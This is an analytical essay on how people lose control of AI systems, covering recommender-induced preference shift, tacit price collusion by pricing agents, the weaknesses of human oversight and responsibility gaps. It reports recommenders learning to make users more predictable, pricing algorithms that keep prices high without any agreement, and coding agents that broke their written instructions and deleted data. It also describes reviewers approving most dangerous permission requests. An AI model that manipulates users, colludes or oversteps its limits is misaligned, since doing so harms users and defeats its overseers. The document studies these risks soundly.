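Ordinary retraining ignores the model's effect on people, but a training method that exploited this effect could be worse for them, as an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows. Suppose there are two groups of users of the same size, and 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other would click on a video. Each prediction moves the group's click rate by a quarter of the prediction's distance from 50 per cent.

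Retraining settles on a prediction of 63.3 per cent for the first group, which is exactly the share who then click. But the average squared error is lower if the model predicts 70 per cent, even though only 65 per cent then click. The exaggerated predictions push the two groups' click rates further from 50 per cent, which makes individual clicks easier to predict.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when a recommender would learn to change its users. A recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by understanding its users better or by changing them. Ordinary training scores each prediction separately, so it gives little reward for changing users in ways that affect only later clicks. Krueger and colleagues describe the incentive to change users as present but hidden.

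In a simulated news service, adding population-based training, a common way to tune models, raised accuracy sooner but also made users' interests change faster and further. The procedure trained 20 recommenders side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. A recommender whose earlier choices had made its users more predictable now got a better score, so the procedure copied it. The objective stayed the same, but what looked like a technical detail had changed which methods training rewarded.

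A recommender trained on long-term engagement has this incentive built into its objective, which includes later clicks. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared several recommenders on simulated users. They scored each recommender's items by how well they suited the users' preferences at the time, and then by how well they suited the preferences the users had at the start.

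| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximizes immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Maximizes long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Maximizes long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term recommender scored best on the usual measure, but its choices had slightly negative value by the users' original standards. A penalty that discouraged shifts away from users' initial preferences, and from the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations, reduced current engagement by about 30 per cent.

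Both papers show that the mechanism is possible, but not that it is common. Krueger and colleagues built their simulation so that each article increased interest in similar ones. Carroll and colleagues made users with certain preferences easier to predict, which gave the recommender an incentive to shift users toward those preferences. Initial preferences are also a questionable standard, since someone who has learned to enjoy jazz may be glad they did. Carroll and colleagues agree that a system shouldn't try to keep people's tastes from changing.

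The conditions for the problem exist outside simulations. Chan and colleagues reported in 2023 that Meta, YouTube and Spotify had already deployed recommenders based on reinforcement learning. These companies' logs show what people click but not what they prefer. To separate its own influence from ordinary changes in taste, a company would have to give some users a different feed for months and compare them with the rest.

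### Experiments on real feeds

Researchers have run such comparisons, mostly on political attitudes. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes two experiments on Meta's platforms, published in 2023. One showed people less from sources that shared their politics, and the other showed them fewer reshared posts. Neither reduced polarization. Another experiment with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and also found little effect on political attitudes.

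A later experiment on X suggests why switching an algorithm off may not reveal its effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to the news release *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. Users who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important. Gauthier and colleagues detected no effect on which party people identified with.

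Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had little effect. Nature Asia reports that the algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and activists, and that people using it were more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching probably had little effect because people kept following those accounts and so kept seeing their posts. The Meta results are therefore compatible with an earlier effect that had already become permanent, but they don't show that it happened.

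Changing what the algorithm promotes can also affect polarization. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes an experiment in which a browser extension rearranged people's feeds. Moving hostile partisan and anti-democratic posts up increased dislike of the other party, and moving them down reduced it. The paper's own controlled experiment found that rewarding engagement in a personalized ranking led people to more extreme content and divided audiences further.

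*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 social media users and measured ten main outcomes, including polarization. Polarization fell, and the rankings also significantly affected users' experiences and the time they spent on the platforms. People intended the drop in polarization, since four of the five rankings were designed to reduce it.

I think these experiments establish that feeds can change political attitudes, at least somewhat. They don't test the more specific theory that a recommender changes people because changed people are easier to engage. The X experiment, for instance, doesn't show whether the effect came from something the algorithm learned, a decision by the company's engineers, or the kinds of post available. Outsiders may also learn about such effects late. X could have made the same comparison at any time, but this experiment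 ran in 2023 and *Nature* published it in April 2026.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Pricing software can create a loop between competitors, because each seller's price is data for the others. Suppose two petrol stations each earn $1,000 a day when both charge a high price, and $600 when both charge a low one. If one undercuts the other, it earns $1,500 on the first day, then $600 a day once its rival matches the new price. Over three days it earns $2,700, compared with $3,000 if it had left its price alone. If the rival's software reacts within minutes, the station gains hardly anything from undercutting, even on the first day. Both stations can therefore keep prices high without communicating.

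Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple programs can learn by trial and error to keep prices high. The programs set prices in a simulated market, with no instruction to cooperate and no way to communicate. Their prices usually settled well above the competitive level. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and then both gradually raised their prices again. The threat of such a price war keeps prices high. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, in a market much more stable than most real ones.

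Assad and colleagues looked for the effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In places where two stations competed, profit margins rose if both adopted the software, by 28 per cent according to the first version of the study in 2020, but not if only one did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted it, which is consistent with the software needing time to learn. The study's main weakness is that the researchers didn't know which stations used the software, and had to infer it from sudden changes in how stations set prices.

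Language models may need much less time to reach high prices. Fish and colleagues reported in 2024 that pricing agents built on GPT-4 quickly set prices above the competitive level in simulated markets. Small, seemingly harmless differences in the wording of their instructions changed how high the prices went.

Drivers could see what petrol cost but not what it would have cost without the software. Germany's competition authority was better placed to detect its effect, because stations have had to report their price changes to it since 2013. Even so, nobody could have seen the rise in margins on the day a station installed the software, and a check six months later would probably have missed it too.

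### Software that sets rents

Chan and colleagues illustrate systemic, delayed harm with an algorithm that may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. They cite a 2022 investigation by the news organization ProPublica into RealPage's software, which recommends rents to landlords.

In this case, unlike in the simulations, people connected the competitors. The US Department of Justice and several states sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that landlords gave it confidential lease information, which its software used to recommend rents to competing landlords. RealPage denied breaking the law. In November 2025 the department and the company proposed a settlement, subject to court approval. The settlement would stop the software from using competitors' confidential data to set current rents, and would let RealPage train its models on such data only if it was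 at least a year old.

If the allegations against RealPage are right, "loss of control" is a poor description of most of what happened. Landlords chose to share their data, though they didn't have to know how the model worked or how much it would raise rents in a particular city. RealPage could compare its recommendations each month with the rents landlords then charged. A tenant whose rent went up by $50 couldn't tell whether the cause was the software or a shortage of flats.

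## Does human oversight restore control?

A company that can see how its software affects rents can also change the software. This is the basic case for human oversight, which means that a person can monitor, correct, override or stop a system. People may lose little control by leaving a system's method unspecified if someone understands what the system does well and badly, has time to check its work, and has the authority and means to stop it.

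A branch manager at the imaginary bank could notice a problem with its model and step in without knowing how training set the weights. In the old town, the model refused 10 per cent of applicants. If training happened to produce the rule that refuses anyone with a new job, the model will refuse 25 per cent in the city. If she tracks the refusal rate, she will see the jump. If she then reads 50 of the refused files, she will find no missed payment in about 40 of them. She can pause the model and decide those cases by hand.

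But this manager knows the usual refusal rate, can read the files and is allowed to pause the model. An overseer who lacks any one of these may have very little control.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep meaningful control over lethal force, but nobody had a detailed theory of what such control was. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed one that also applies to civilian systems such as self-driving cars.

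They argue that a person "in the loop" may control nothing important, for example if the job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes the same point about people who supervise systems that work much faster and on a much larger scale than they can. Even influence over the outcome isn't enough for control if the person doesn't understand what the system can do.

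Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. On that account, people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. In their adaptation, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the way people decide, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

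The first is **tracking**. The system's behaviour must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, so that if those reasons or the facts changed, its behaviour would change appropriately. One of their examples is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, much as the skin-cancer model relied on ink marks. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

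The second is **tracing**. The system's actions must be traceable to what the 2018 paper, as quoted in *Many roads lead to Rome*, calls "a proper moral understanding" on the part of at least one person who designs or uses it. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who is responsible for a crash because they chose to drink beforehand. Similarly, a pilot who will rely on an automatic collision-avoidance system should check in advance that the cockpit will allow a correct response in an emergency. The pilot also relies on engineers and inspectors, so an accident may be traced to them instead.

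We can test the bank's model against both conditions. The bank's reason for refusing people is that they are unlikely to repay. Suppose an applicant in the city has a new job and has never missed a payment. The missed-payment rule approves her, but would refuse her if she had missed one. The new-job rule refuses her in both cases, so it doesn't track the bank's reason, however accurate it was on the old loans.

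Tracing may fail whichever rule the bank gets, because the knowledge it requires is split between the supplier and the bank. The supplier's engineers can find out what was unusual about the old town, but they may not know about the city branch. The bank's managers know the city but have never seen the training data. The bank could fix this before opening the branch by asking where the data came from and making one person responsible for comparing the two places.

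Both conditions leave room for dispute. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree, and people can disagree about whose reasons a system should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control may track a legislator's reasons rather than its operator's, and that it can still pursue a bad goal. A bank also can't use their theory to predict how often its loan officers will notice a wrong score.

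### How well people catch mistakes

Psychologists studied this question long before machine learning was common. In 1999, Skitka and colleagues had people do a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. This tendency to defer to a machine is called automation bias.

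Many policies nevertheless rely on a person to catch the machine's errors. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents from around the world and found three approaches to human oversight.

| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | An agency can escape the rule by adding a token human step |
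| Insist on human discretion | 14 | People often override the algorithm when they shouldn't |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines it, and its usual ingredients are hard to achieve or don't improve decisions |

The counts don't represent policy in general, because Green deliberately included ten documents about controversial American risk scores. The evidence on how people behave matters more. When police in London checked the matches suggested by a live facial recognition system, they judged three times as many correct as actually were.

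Judges in the United States often depart from risk scores, mostly to detain people whose scores are low enough for release. These departures aren't necessarily mistakes, because a judge may know something that the score doesn't include. But judges have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score, which is harder to defend.

Doctors at the American hospital studied by Obermeyer and colleagues also corrected little of the software's bias. Green concludes that the "vast majority" of research finds people unable to oversee algorithms reliably. But Green defines oversight as only a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, so the conclusion doesn't apply to a manager who monitors refusal rates or an auditor who tests the model.

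### Approving an agent's requests

Many AI agents ask for permission before they act, which provides unusually good data on how people oversee them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of its requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve requests without reading them. The figure alone is weak evidence of that, because most requests are probably harmless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent.

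In one experiment, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one of the permission requests showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a live database. On the other hand, they knew somebody was evaluating them. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise the result, because it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check. But even if ordinary users caught such commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still miss more than half of them.

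Many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62 per cent of users have at some point used that mode or let the agent run shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer, without approval.

People pay more attention to plans than to requests to run commands. When the agent presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. Many of them may just want something different, so this doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous plan. Still, unlike repeated requests to run commands, a plan comes once, before the work begins, and concerns things the user has opinions about.

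Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's early 2026 study of agent autonomy found that experienced users let the agent work without approval more often but also interrupt it more, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. A summary on the site jc-aiwiki says automatic approval rises from about 20 per cent among newer users to over 40 per cent among the most experienced, while interruptions rise from 5 to about 9 per cent of turns. This looks like a sensible use of attention if users can react before the harm is done, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

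### How developers supervise agents

Interviews help explain these numbers. Dhanorkar and colleagues, in their study published in June 2026, spoke to 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers used agents for work every day, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. The developers described four kinds of oversight:

- Before giving an agent a task, they set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete, and wrote standing instructions.
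- They planned the work with the agent, and often split it into pieces small enough to test separately.
- They watched the agent while it worked, though most rarely did this.
- They reviewed the result afterwards, which they talked about most.

The code was hard to review because there was so much of it and the developers hadn't written it. When an agent fixed one problem, it might also change something elsewhere, so a careful developer had to read everything again. Many developers instead skimmed the code, treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, or accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

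The developers also tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after checking that the lines "looked legit". Passing tests can also be misleading, as the hidden tests by Zhao and colleagues showed.

Developers checked more when the stakes were higher. Some let agents run freely on prototypes, while one working on part of a larger system read and approved every line. Dhanorkar and colleagues don't regard the shortcuts as laziness, since nobody can review everything an agent produces and still save time by using it.

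The study can't show how many mistakes the developers missed. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, and most had generous budgets. They also gave agents fairly small tasks, which made the results easier to check. Many Codex users now delegate work that would take a person a full day, so reviewing agents' work has probably become harder since the interviews.

### The moral crumple zone

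An overseer who misses a mistake may be blamed for it, even if they had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot switched off, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They had rarely practised this because the autopilot normally did it. They made serious errors, but Elish argues that the focus on those errors hid how much the automation had contributed to them.

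Green sees the same thing in government, where agencies and vendors can push accountability onto lower-level staff. The company that made COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, advised staff to override the score when their professional judgment differed. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, reasoning that judges could decide how much weight to give them. Human discretion thus helped justify using the tool, although Green's evidence suggests that people often exercise that discretion badly.

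The bank's loan officer could become a moral crumple zone. An officer with five minutes per file and a target for speed has little chance of spotting a wrong refusal, but the letter still goes out under the officer's name. The term would not fit an officer who had an hour, knew about the fault and sent the refusal anyway. Whether it applies depends on what the person could actually have done.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

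The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. This category covers areas including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Most video recommenders, pricing tools and coding agents fall outside this category.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires designers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Designers can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the operator to carry out, or do both. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to do the following:

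| Requirement | At the imaginary bank | What might get in the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Compare refusal rates between branches | The supplier doesn't explain where the old loans came from |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Train loan officers to question the score | Training doesn't give them more time per file |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know what a score of 612 means | The explanation is too technical |
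| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Approve somebody the model refused | Officers must defend every override to a superior |
| Stop the system safely | Pause automatic refusals | Thousands of letters have already gone out |

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the operator acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

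A second reviewer helps little unless both reviewers are reasonably good. If each caught 13.6 per cent of errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch about 25 per cent. People trained to compare faces may do much better, but Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most of the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in an amendment that entered into force on 27 July. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit assessment and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

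The amended law covers older systems only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, although high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank that starts using a scoring model in November 2027 and makes no significant changes to its design may therefore never have to meet Article 14.

### When review helps

Reviewers sometimes do catch a machine's mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that a technical fault had produced some wrong scores, and that staff were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. The staff also had other information, including what the caller had told them. Green acknowledges this result as an exception.

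Whether review helps overall also depends on how often the system is wrong. Let p be the share of its decisions that are wrong, c the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and w the share of right decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

pc > (1 − p)w.

Suppose the bank's software makes 5,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who corrects half of the errors but also overturns 2 per cent of the 4,900 correct decisions fixes 50 errors and adds 98. In the city, where the new-job rule gets 2,290 of 10,000 decisions wrong, the same reviewer would fix 1,145 errors and add only about 154.

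So a reviewer who makes an accurate system worse can make a faulty one much better. But the formula treats all errors as equally bad, and preventing one disaster may outweigh many small mistakes by the reviewer. Despite its results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Oversight before the agent acts

Reviewing each action separately works badly when an agent takes hundreds of them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing much of the oversight before the agent starts. It gives the example of a research leader whose agent answers emails and schedules meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. She would save hardly any time if she approved each one.

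The agent has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, such as a full calendar. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals go to them. The leader cares about supervising her students and would object to this pattern, though not to any single refusal. In terms of meaningful human control, the agent tracks her immediate reasons but not her longer-term commitments.

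Baum and colleagues want her to write down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations it should weigh, and when it must ask her. She might require it to ask before declining the same student twice or sending anyone an unpublished manuscript. She then checks the agent's record for patterns, revises the instructions, and repeats the process. She still steps in while the agent works, but mainly in situations she has chosen in advance.

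The proposal is philosophical, and Baum and colleagues don't test it. It has some indirect support, since developers already set limits and plan with their agents, and users reject far more plans than permission requests. But the agents at Replit and PocketOS also had written instructions, and broke them. Baum and colleagues agree that instructions alone aren't enough, and want technical limits on what the agent can do. They think operators should postpone high-risk uses if agents can't be made to follow the instructions reliably.

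They also warn of "oversight theatre", in which an organisation keeps neat instructions and inspection records that don't change what the agent does. Careful inspection takes time, and a busy person without good tools will probably stop doing it.

One safeguard is to measure whether the oversight works. Green proposes requiring government agencies to justify in writing their use of an algorithm, provide evidence that the planned oversight is effective, and get public approval before they start. The bank could collect similar evidence by giving 50 old applications deliberately wrong scores and mixing them into its officers' ordinary work, without acting on the results. If the officers caught only seven, the bank would know it couldn't rely on them to correct the model.

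## If nobody fully controlled the system, is anybody responsible for the harm?

Suppose the bank runs that test, finds that its officers catch only seven of 50 wrong scores, and changes nothing. If the model then refuses people it should have approved, the bank's managers can hardly say they had no warning. It is harder to say who is to blame if the supplier tested the model properly, the bank asked sensible questions, and the officers did their best.

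### Blame, control and knowledge

Most people think it unfair to blame somebody for something they couldn't control or couldn't have known about. Philosophers call these two requirements for blame the control condition and the epistemic condition. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She isn't to blame for the damage if she drives responsibly, has the car checked regularly and couldn't have foreseen the failure. She would be to blame if a mechanic had warned her about the wheel a week earlier.

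Blame is only one kind of responsibility. Accountability is a duty to explain what happened and bear the consequences, and liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or accept a penalty. A company may have both even if nobody who works there did anything wrong.

### Matthias's argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines would break the usual link between harm and blame. Normally, a machine's manual describes what it will do. An operator who follows the manual controls the machine and is responsible for the result, but if the machine doesn't behave as described, the manufacturer is responsible. The same applies to a candle, even though its manual is unwritten. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

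One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that keeps learning from the traffic in an office building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The operator didn't tell it to do that. The manufacturer can say that the system has changed its own parameters since installation, so nobody at the company could have predicted this behaviour.

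The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes being able to predict it.
2. If a machine learns, neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control some of its actions.
3. The machine isn't responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm it does.
5. Society won't give up such machines, so there will be more and more of this harm.

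Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap. The term now usually refers to a harm for which somebody seems to deserve blame, but no person meets the conditions for blame.

Matthias acknowledges that blameless accidents already happen. If a vehicle on Mars falls into a hole during a sandstorm while a technician on Earth is steering it by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss. Matthias worries that machine learning turns these occasional accidents into a normal part of life.

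The second step is strongest for machines that learn while in use. The bank's model stays the same after training, so the supplier can test the exact model the bank will run. Matthias thinks fixed neural networks are a problem too, because people can't read the rule directly and can only test the network. But testing may still show what the rule does. Many of today's AI agents also have fixed parameters, but what they do depends on files, messages and web pages that their designers have never seen.

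### Somebody chose to use it

People can be responsible for using a machine they can't control. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* contrasts being hit by lightning with being hit by an autonomous drone that somebody knowingly switched on.

Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote. The manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts if the manual didn't properly warn of the dangers, but Matthias calls this "a different point" from responsibility for a particular action. The distinction is correct, but it may not matter much to the executive, because a person who wants to know whom to blame will usually be satisfied with blaming the company that sold a dangerous lift without saying so.

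This reply moves the question from the machine's action to an earlier human decision, but it doesn't cover cases where that decision was reasonable. The decision to use the lifts was reasonable if the manufacturer warned of the danger, the building's owner took sensible precautions, and the lifts were still worth having.

### How much control does blame require?

The first step of Matthias's argument may set too strict a condition for responsibility. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) imagines an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle and sends it out without trying to anticipate or reduce the risks. It injures bystanders. She couldn't control the vehicle or predict its movements, but she is plainly to blame because she should have taken more care.

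Königs concludes that responsibility gaps can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, and asks those who believe in such gaps for an example. The example would have to be conduct that is blameless when an autonomous system causes the harm, but would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine had caused it. Königs doesn't deny that such cases exist, but thinks nobody has described them clearly.

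The lending example may be a case of harm for which nobody is to blame. If a programmer had written "refuse anyone with a new job", somebody at the bank could have read the rule and seen that it would be wrong for the city, so releasing it there would have been careless. If training produces the same rule by chance, and the model passes every test that a careful supplier would run, the bank refuses the same people but nobody has been careless. Whether anyone is to blame therefore depends on what a careful supplier would test. Once checking for pairs of facts that always occur together becomes standard practice, a supplier that skips the check is to blame.

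Matthias argues that statistical knowledge isn't enough to make someone responsible, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't go wrong. That is true, but people often deserve blame for harm they could foresee only statistically. A hospital that knew 3 lifts in 100 would trap patients couldn't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which three.

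Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Tigard treats responsibility as a flexible practice that includes asking people to explain themselves as well as blaming them. Kiener (2025) goes further and argues that there is too much responsibility, because many people are responsible for the harm an AI system does.

The disagreement is about what counts as reasonable care. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses Simpson and Müller's argument that bridges sometimes collapse without anybody being culpable. People accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions, and Simpson and Müller think the same can hold for AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, while the standards for AI are still disputed.

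### Control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that harm by an autonomous machine is either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers, regulators or others, so any blame belongs to someone. They think the debate should focus instead on what they call a control gap, which exists when a machine is riskier than is morally acceptable.

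*Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) defines a control gap as a difference between the causal control an agent has and the moral control it should have, and proposes a "duty of moral control". The advantage is that people can look for a control gap before anyone gets hurt. The bank could ask now whether its model is safe enough for the city, while a search for someone to blame starts only after the refusals.

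But a defender of responsibility gaps could accept nearly all of this. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp say some harm is blameless, and Matthias says nobody is responsible for some harm. The remaining dispute is whether such harm still calls for blame. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes to split it into two more precise concepts, one for problems of knowledge and one for problems of control.

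Philosophers also disagree about whether responsibility gaps matter. Königs thinks that the gaps, if they exist, don't matter much. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap that leaves people unmoved makes no sense. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), argues that some gaps are welcome, because a machine can relieve people of choices in which every option is morally bad. This argument may apply to deciding who gets a ventilator during a shortage, but it hardly applies to a bank that wrongly refuses a loan.

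Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can legitimately avoid blame will try less hard to prevent harm. Königs answers that careless people can't legitimately avoid blame, so people still have a reason to take care. This seems right about what people deserve, but in practice their incentive also depends on whether anybody can find out who was careless, which can be difficult in a chain of suppliers.

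### Taking responsibility without blame

Goetze argued in 2022 that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they design even when they aren't to blame for the harm. Goetze accepts that there is a real problem about blame, but argues that "moral entanglement" between designers and their systems gives designers vicarious responsibility, meaning responsibility for what somebody or something else did. Similarly, when a small child breaks a neighbour's window, we expect the parent to apologise and pay for it, even though the parent may have done nothing wrong.

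Baum and colleagues, who proposed oversight before an agent acts, reach a similar conclusion about operators. The research leader must answer for what her agent did, even if she was not at fault, because she could have taken precautions earlier. *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* considers whether a person could take responsibility for AI-caused harm simply by saying so.

These views give the victim somebody to talk to, which a search for blame may not do. But if designers owe the same apology whether or not they were careful, nobody can infer from the apology whether they were. The victim and everybody else still need another way to find out.

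### Four kinds of gap

Most of the replies so far concern blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this focus is too narrow, and distinguish four responsibility gaps. The table gives their examples, with an assessment of how much of each gap remains after the replies.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | After the replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | An avoidable crash of an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented | Much smaller, since it covers only cases where everyone took reasonable care |
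| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own decisions | A doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI | Survives, because a duty to explain doesn't give the doctor an explanation |
| Public accountability | Officials who can justify their decisions to the public | A government relies on a private company's system | Survives, because the public still can't examine the system |
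| Active responsibility | People who know it is their job to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do it | Managers look only at the technical benefits of AI | Survives, and leads to the carelessness that Königs condemns |

Learning machines are only one cause of these gaps. Large bureaucracies and companies created some of them long before AI, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that AI adds new versions. In public administration, for example, officials who met citizens face to face once had a lot of discretion. Much of that discretion has moved to the programmers who turn the law into software and the analysts who handle the data. Citizens don't meet these people, who often work for private contractors. In some American states, contractors have been unable or unwilling to explain mistakes in the systems that allocate welfare benefits.

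The moral accountability gap at the bank would remain even if everyone agreed that the supplier was to blame, because the loan officer still couldn't tell the applicant why she got a score of 612. Better explanations of the score might close that gap without changing the mind of a manager who thinks fairness is someone else's responsibility.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Sometimes a person deserves blame, but nobody can identify that person or hold them accountable. In 1996, when most software still consisted of rules that people had written, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability. In 2022, Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, applied these barriers to machine learning.

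Nissenbaum's first barrier is the problem of many hands. When a large group builds something, each member may contribute or know too little to be singled out. Machine learning involves even more people, since designers often use data, software tools and partly trained models from people they have never met. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's typical list for one automated car includes the driver, the carmaker, two software companies, other drivers whose data trained the system, and several public agencies. *Find the Gap* adds that people in such organisations rarely have roles in which they must answer to those the system may harm. Königs is optimistic about blame, but he explicitly leaves the problem of many hands aside.

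The second barrier is bugs. Programmers know that nearly all large programs contain errors, so people are inclined to treat a harmful error as bad luck. They are even more inclined to do so with machine learning, because designers expect a model to be wrong some of the time. The bank's supplier could say that a wrong refusal is part of the model's 5.8 per cent error rate. That would be a fair description if the errors were scattered at random, but it is a poor excuse if nearly all of them fall on people with new jobs.

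The third is the computer as scapegoat. People blame the machine because it comes between their actions and the harm, and describing software as intelligent or autonomous makes that easier.

The fourth is ownership without liability. Software companies have long claimed strong rights over their products while using licences to disclaim responsibility for what the products do. Suppliers of models and data can do the same, and trade secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to show what went wrong. Matthias has also come to stress the power of companies. The Irish Times (2023) reports his view that closing the responsibility gap means tackling firms such as Google and Apple.

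These barriers need different remedies from a responsibility gap. If nobody was at fault, searching harder for a culprit won't help, and society has to decide who bears the loss. But if several people were at fault and nobody can tell who did what, records of who chose the data, who tested the model and who approved its use would help a great deal. Cooper and colleagues also treat accountability as a relationship, which the political scientist Mark Bovens defines as one where an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgment and sometimes impose consequences. To make the bank accountable in this sense, somebody must decide who owes an explanation to whom, because the applicant has probably never heard of the supplier.

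### Does agency leave responsibility unchanged?

Chan and colleagues argue that a system's agency does not reduce people's responsibility or shift it onto the machine. Other writers had called AI agency a myth that hides the people behind the technology. Chan and colleagues share that concern, but they think people who deny AI agency won't notice when they are giving up their own.

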